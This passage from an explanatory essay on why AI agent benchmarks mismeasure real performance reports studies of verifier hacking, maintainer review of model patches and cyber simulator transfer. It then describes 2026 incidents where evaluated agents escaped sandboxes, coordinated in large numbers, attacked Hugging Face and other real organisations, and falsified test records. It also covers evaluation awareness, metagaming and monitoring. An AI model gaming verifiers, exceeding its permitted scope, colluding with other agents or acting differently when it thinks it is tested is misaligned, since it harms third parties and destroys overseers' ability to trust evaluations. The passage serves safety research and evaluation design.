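A typical benchmark for these agents gives them tasks in sandboxes, each with a verifier, a program that checks the result to determine whether the agent succeeded. The verifier is part of the measurement channel, and it can be wrong about a program just as a grasp detector can be wrong about a carton.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for verifiers that agents could fool. They added an instruction to each task telling agents to look for ways to pass without solving it as intended. In more than 40,000 runs, agents hacked 395 of the tasks at least once. The researchers then ran more trials on those 395 with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Using automatic classification and spot checks by hand, they confirmed 331 tasks as hackable, or 18% of the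 original set.

The further trials produced 3,632 successful hacks. The researchers sorted them into categories, and one run can belong to several.

| Category | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Wrote a program that passes the tests but has no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Made up the expected results without computing them |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Met the wording of the task but not its purpose |
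| Structural extraction | 529 | Read the verifier's code or the answer key |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaced system tools or standard software libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Used a trivial method that happened to pass |
| Mutable-input tampering | 322 | Changed shared data by an indirect route |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Added unused code to satisfy an automatic check of the text |
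| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulated timers, counters or scores |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakened security while reporting compliance |
| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | Described the exploit as legitimate work |

Because the agents had instructions to cheat, these figures are better evidence about the verifiers than about the models. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 1,027 of its 2,462 runs, compared with 151 of 1,664 for GPT-5.4 and 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts don't show whether a model solved a task properly because it was reluctant to cheat or because it couldn't find a way to.

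If a developer moved one of these programs to a second sandbox with the same verifier, it would presumably pass again, and the transfer gap would be zero. Live use would expose some of the hacks quickly, since a hollow program fails the first time a customer needs a result that the tests didn't cover. But a server with weakened security may serve its users well for years, until an intruder finds it. Failure in use is therefore an unreliable sign of an exploit here too.

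### What maintainers would accept

The programmers who maintain an open-source project review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the shared code. Their decision is closer to the intended use than an automatic test is. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with test results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 projects whose grader runs tests on each proposed fix.

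METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a person had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided the models' results by this baseline to account for variation in the maintainers' judgement.

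Suppose a model passes the grader on 60% of issues and maintainers would merge its change on 30%, a gap of 30 percentage points. Dividing the merge rate by the baseline of 0.68 raises it to 44% and reduces the gap to 16 points. In METR's data, this adjustment reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even allowing for the baseline, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

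The gap includes changes that did not solve the problem, changes that broke unrelated code, and many that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A working fix in poor style is not an exploit, and neither was the strong-motor walker's gait. Some of the changes that did not solve the problem may have been honest errors that the tests missed.

The grader can also be too strict. In a small check, METR found that it rejected a valid change on one of 27 issues. OpenAI warns that tests taken from merged changes can be too strict because programmers write them to confirm one particular change, not to recognise every correct solution.

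METR doesn't claim that the models can't do acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but the trend was not statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field at their release.

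The 68% baseline means that the maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had merged, although they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Competent reviewers can want slightly different code, so even a project's own maintainers don't provide a single fixed standard to use as the reference.

### Transfer between cyber simulators

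Security teams sometimes attack their own networks to find weaknesses, and researchers train agents to do this work. An agent that practised on a company's live network could damage it, so researchers train agents in simulators. Simulators represent machines and actions differently, and a policy trained in one usually can't run in another.

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained policies in a simulator called CyberWheel and ran them in other simulators without further training. They translated each simulator's observations and actions into a shared description of the stages of an attack. In some runs they added an encoder, a neural network trained to make observations from two simulators look alike. The table gives the results for NetSecGame, a simulator fairly similar to CyberWheel.

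| Method | Win rate in CyberWheel | Win rate in NetSecGame | Transfer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | not reported | 0.2% | – |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | 8.2 |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% | 51.7 |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 15.3 |

The gap between CyberWheel and NetSecGame shrank from 51.7 to 15.3 points because the policy did much worse in CyberWheel. Its win rate in NetSecGame also fell slightly. Saika and colleagues take the smaller gap as evidence that the encoder learned something general, but the policy with the smallest gap is the weakest of the three trained policies. The policy trained with translation alone has the largest gap and wins most often in NetSecGame.

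The encoder helped much more in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel. The policy won all 20 episodes there with the encoder and none with translation alone.

The study's realistic reference is an emulator that builds a small network from containers and virtual machines running real services. Saika and colleagues did not report how often the transferred policies won there. They compared the mix of action types each policy used with that of a policy evaluated directly on the emulator. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two mixes are identical. The transferred policies scored 0.087 and 0.085, and a policy that had not gone through the translation scored 0.111. This is weak evidence of transfer, because a policy could have an identical mix and still apply the actions in the wrong order or to the wrong machine.

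They leave full emulation to future work and expect practical obstacles, including mismatched software versions, delayed feedback and services that behave differently from one run to the next. Even a complete emulation would lack the staff and customers of a real company.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked live systems they were not meant to reach. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards because the aim was to measure what they could do. They bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a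 company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were trying to do. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

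Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among these 198. The agents had found an illegitimate way to produce the flags, but they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained each flag.

METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer contained no check that the agents needed to fool. The flags they already had would have been enough, and the attack did not improve their scores.

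In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents also falsified some of the recorded results of their actions, always in small tests. This is close to reward tampering, since the agents expected the scorer to read those records. METR cautions that it relied heavily on unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts, that a small part of the activity was missing, and that it could not run the main model itself.

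Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI, its staff first observed disallowed internet access in late May.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left internet access open.

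The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Its written reasoning eventually recognised, in all four runs, that the system was real. None of the runs stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.
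- An internal research model broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, which were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident, which the original search had missed. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which a model then reviewed, and Anthropic found no other incidents as serious.

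### Why working on a real system did not make it legitimate

The attacks worked on real servers holding real data, so the sim-to-real test doesn't classify them as exploits. Using deployment conditions as the reference doesn't necessarily change this. If a security company defines D as "production networks", Hugging Face's servers belong to D and resemble it much more closely than any sandbox does.

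The missing condition is permission. A security firm hired by Hugging Face could legitimately use the same techniques on the same servers, and the attack would succeed just as often. So D has to specify whose systems the agent may touch and on what terms. A trial on a live server can't supply that information, because the server responds to a command the same way whether or not its owner has agreed.

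OpenAI's agents also exceeded the limits of their task. The benchmark was meant to measure whether an agent could exploit a particular weakness in a particular program. An answer obtained elsewhere is not evidence of that ability, even if the agent broke into a real company to get it. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Some reasoned that the group's research into cheating would be useful to all of them.

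Anthropic's cases are less clear. In its prompts, Anthropic set no limits on where to look for the flag and wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. It therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it also says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that were less than ideal. Its designers would have rejected the route whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The model's belief matters instead for predicting how it would behave on a system it knew to be real.

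### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It becomes a problem when the model behaves differently as a result, as Volkswagen's cars did on the test bench.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and measured how well models could tell which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5, and a human baseline reached 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to recognise in transcripts of agents using tools than in ordinary chats.

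A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether recognising tests affected models they had trained not to take covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from the people they work for. In the researchers' tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell after this training from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore be absent in ordinary use.

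The effect on a test result is easy to work out. Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share q₁ of runs when it takes the situation for a test, and in a share q₂ when it doesn't. If it recognises a sandbox as a test in a share a of runs, the testers will observe

observed rate = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₂

Suppose the rate is q₁ = 1% when the model thinks it is in a test and q₂ = 20% when it thinks it is in live use. A sandbox that the model recognises 90% of the time gives a rate of 2.9%, and one that it recognises 88% of the time gives 3.3%. Because these rates are close, a developer might conclude that the result holds across environments. But in live use, where the model mistakes its surroundings for a test only 5% of the time, the rate is 19%. Testing in more sandboxes of the same sort would make the developer's wrong conclusion look better supported.

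Schoen's models behaved better when they suspected a test, but the incidents of 2026 show that this suspicion can also lead a model to do harm. Mythos 5 went ahead with an attack because it had concluded that nothing around it was real. Here q₁ is higher than q₂, so a developer who saw the attack only in a sandbox might overestimate how often the model would attack a system it knew to be live.

OpenAI's agents showed a related behaviour that OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model tries to get a higher reward by reasoning explicitly about how its training or evaluation works. The agents knew they were in a benchmark, and they based much of what they did on a detailed but false theory of its scorer. An evaluator who read only the scoring code could not have predicted this behaviour.

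### Tests from real use, and their limits

One remedy is to build tests from real use, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI described a version of this in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Researchers take past conversations with users, remove identifying details and delete the old model's last reply. The new model then writes its own reply, which the researchers check for unwanted behaviour.

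Testing a new agent by replaying records of an old one's deployment works best for conversations. An agent that repairs a server issues a command, reads the response and decides what to do next. If the new agent issues a different command from the old one, the recorded response no longer applies, and the testers need a working copy of the server as it was at that moment. That copy may contain customers' data, and the agent may recognize it as a copy.

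Past use also reflects what people asked of the old model. Users may give a more capable agent longer tasks and wider access, so D changes with the system, as it does with the bank's loan model. Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a sample. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no example.

Another approach is to monitor how the agent works as well as what it delivers. Bercovich and colleagues had a language model rate transcripts for signs of hacking. Its AUC was 0.97 when the transcripts included the agent's full reasoning and 0.92 when they showed only actions and their results. At a 5% false alarm rate on honest runs, the share of hacks caught fell from 82% to 44%. The test compared honest runs with runs in which agents had followed an instruction to cheat, so the monitor may do worse against an agent that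 cheats without being asked or falsifies its records.

Anthropic has also begun to intervene during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Stepping in this early limits the damage from a test, but evaluators learn less about what the model would have done next.

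Outside reviewers can check a developer's account. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees would have access comparable to Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The METR employees would still depend on test transcripts for much of their evidence about an unreleased model.

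These remedies can work against one another. Anthropic points out that cyber tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a model has left the exercise. Making a sandbox harder to tell from a live system reduces evaluation awareness, but it also makes it easier for a model to mistake a live system for a sandbox. Connecting a test to the internet would make it more realistic but would expose other people's systems.

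Part of this conflict disappears if the limits on an agent apply in simulations too. An agent that touches only the machines on an agreed list doesn't need to know which of them are real. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented its incidents. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway. Testers can safely check whether an agent respects such a list by placing a forbidden machine inside the sandbox. But if the agent recognises that machine as a trap and leaves it alone, they may again learn only how it behaves in tests.
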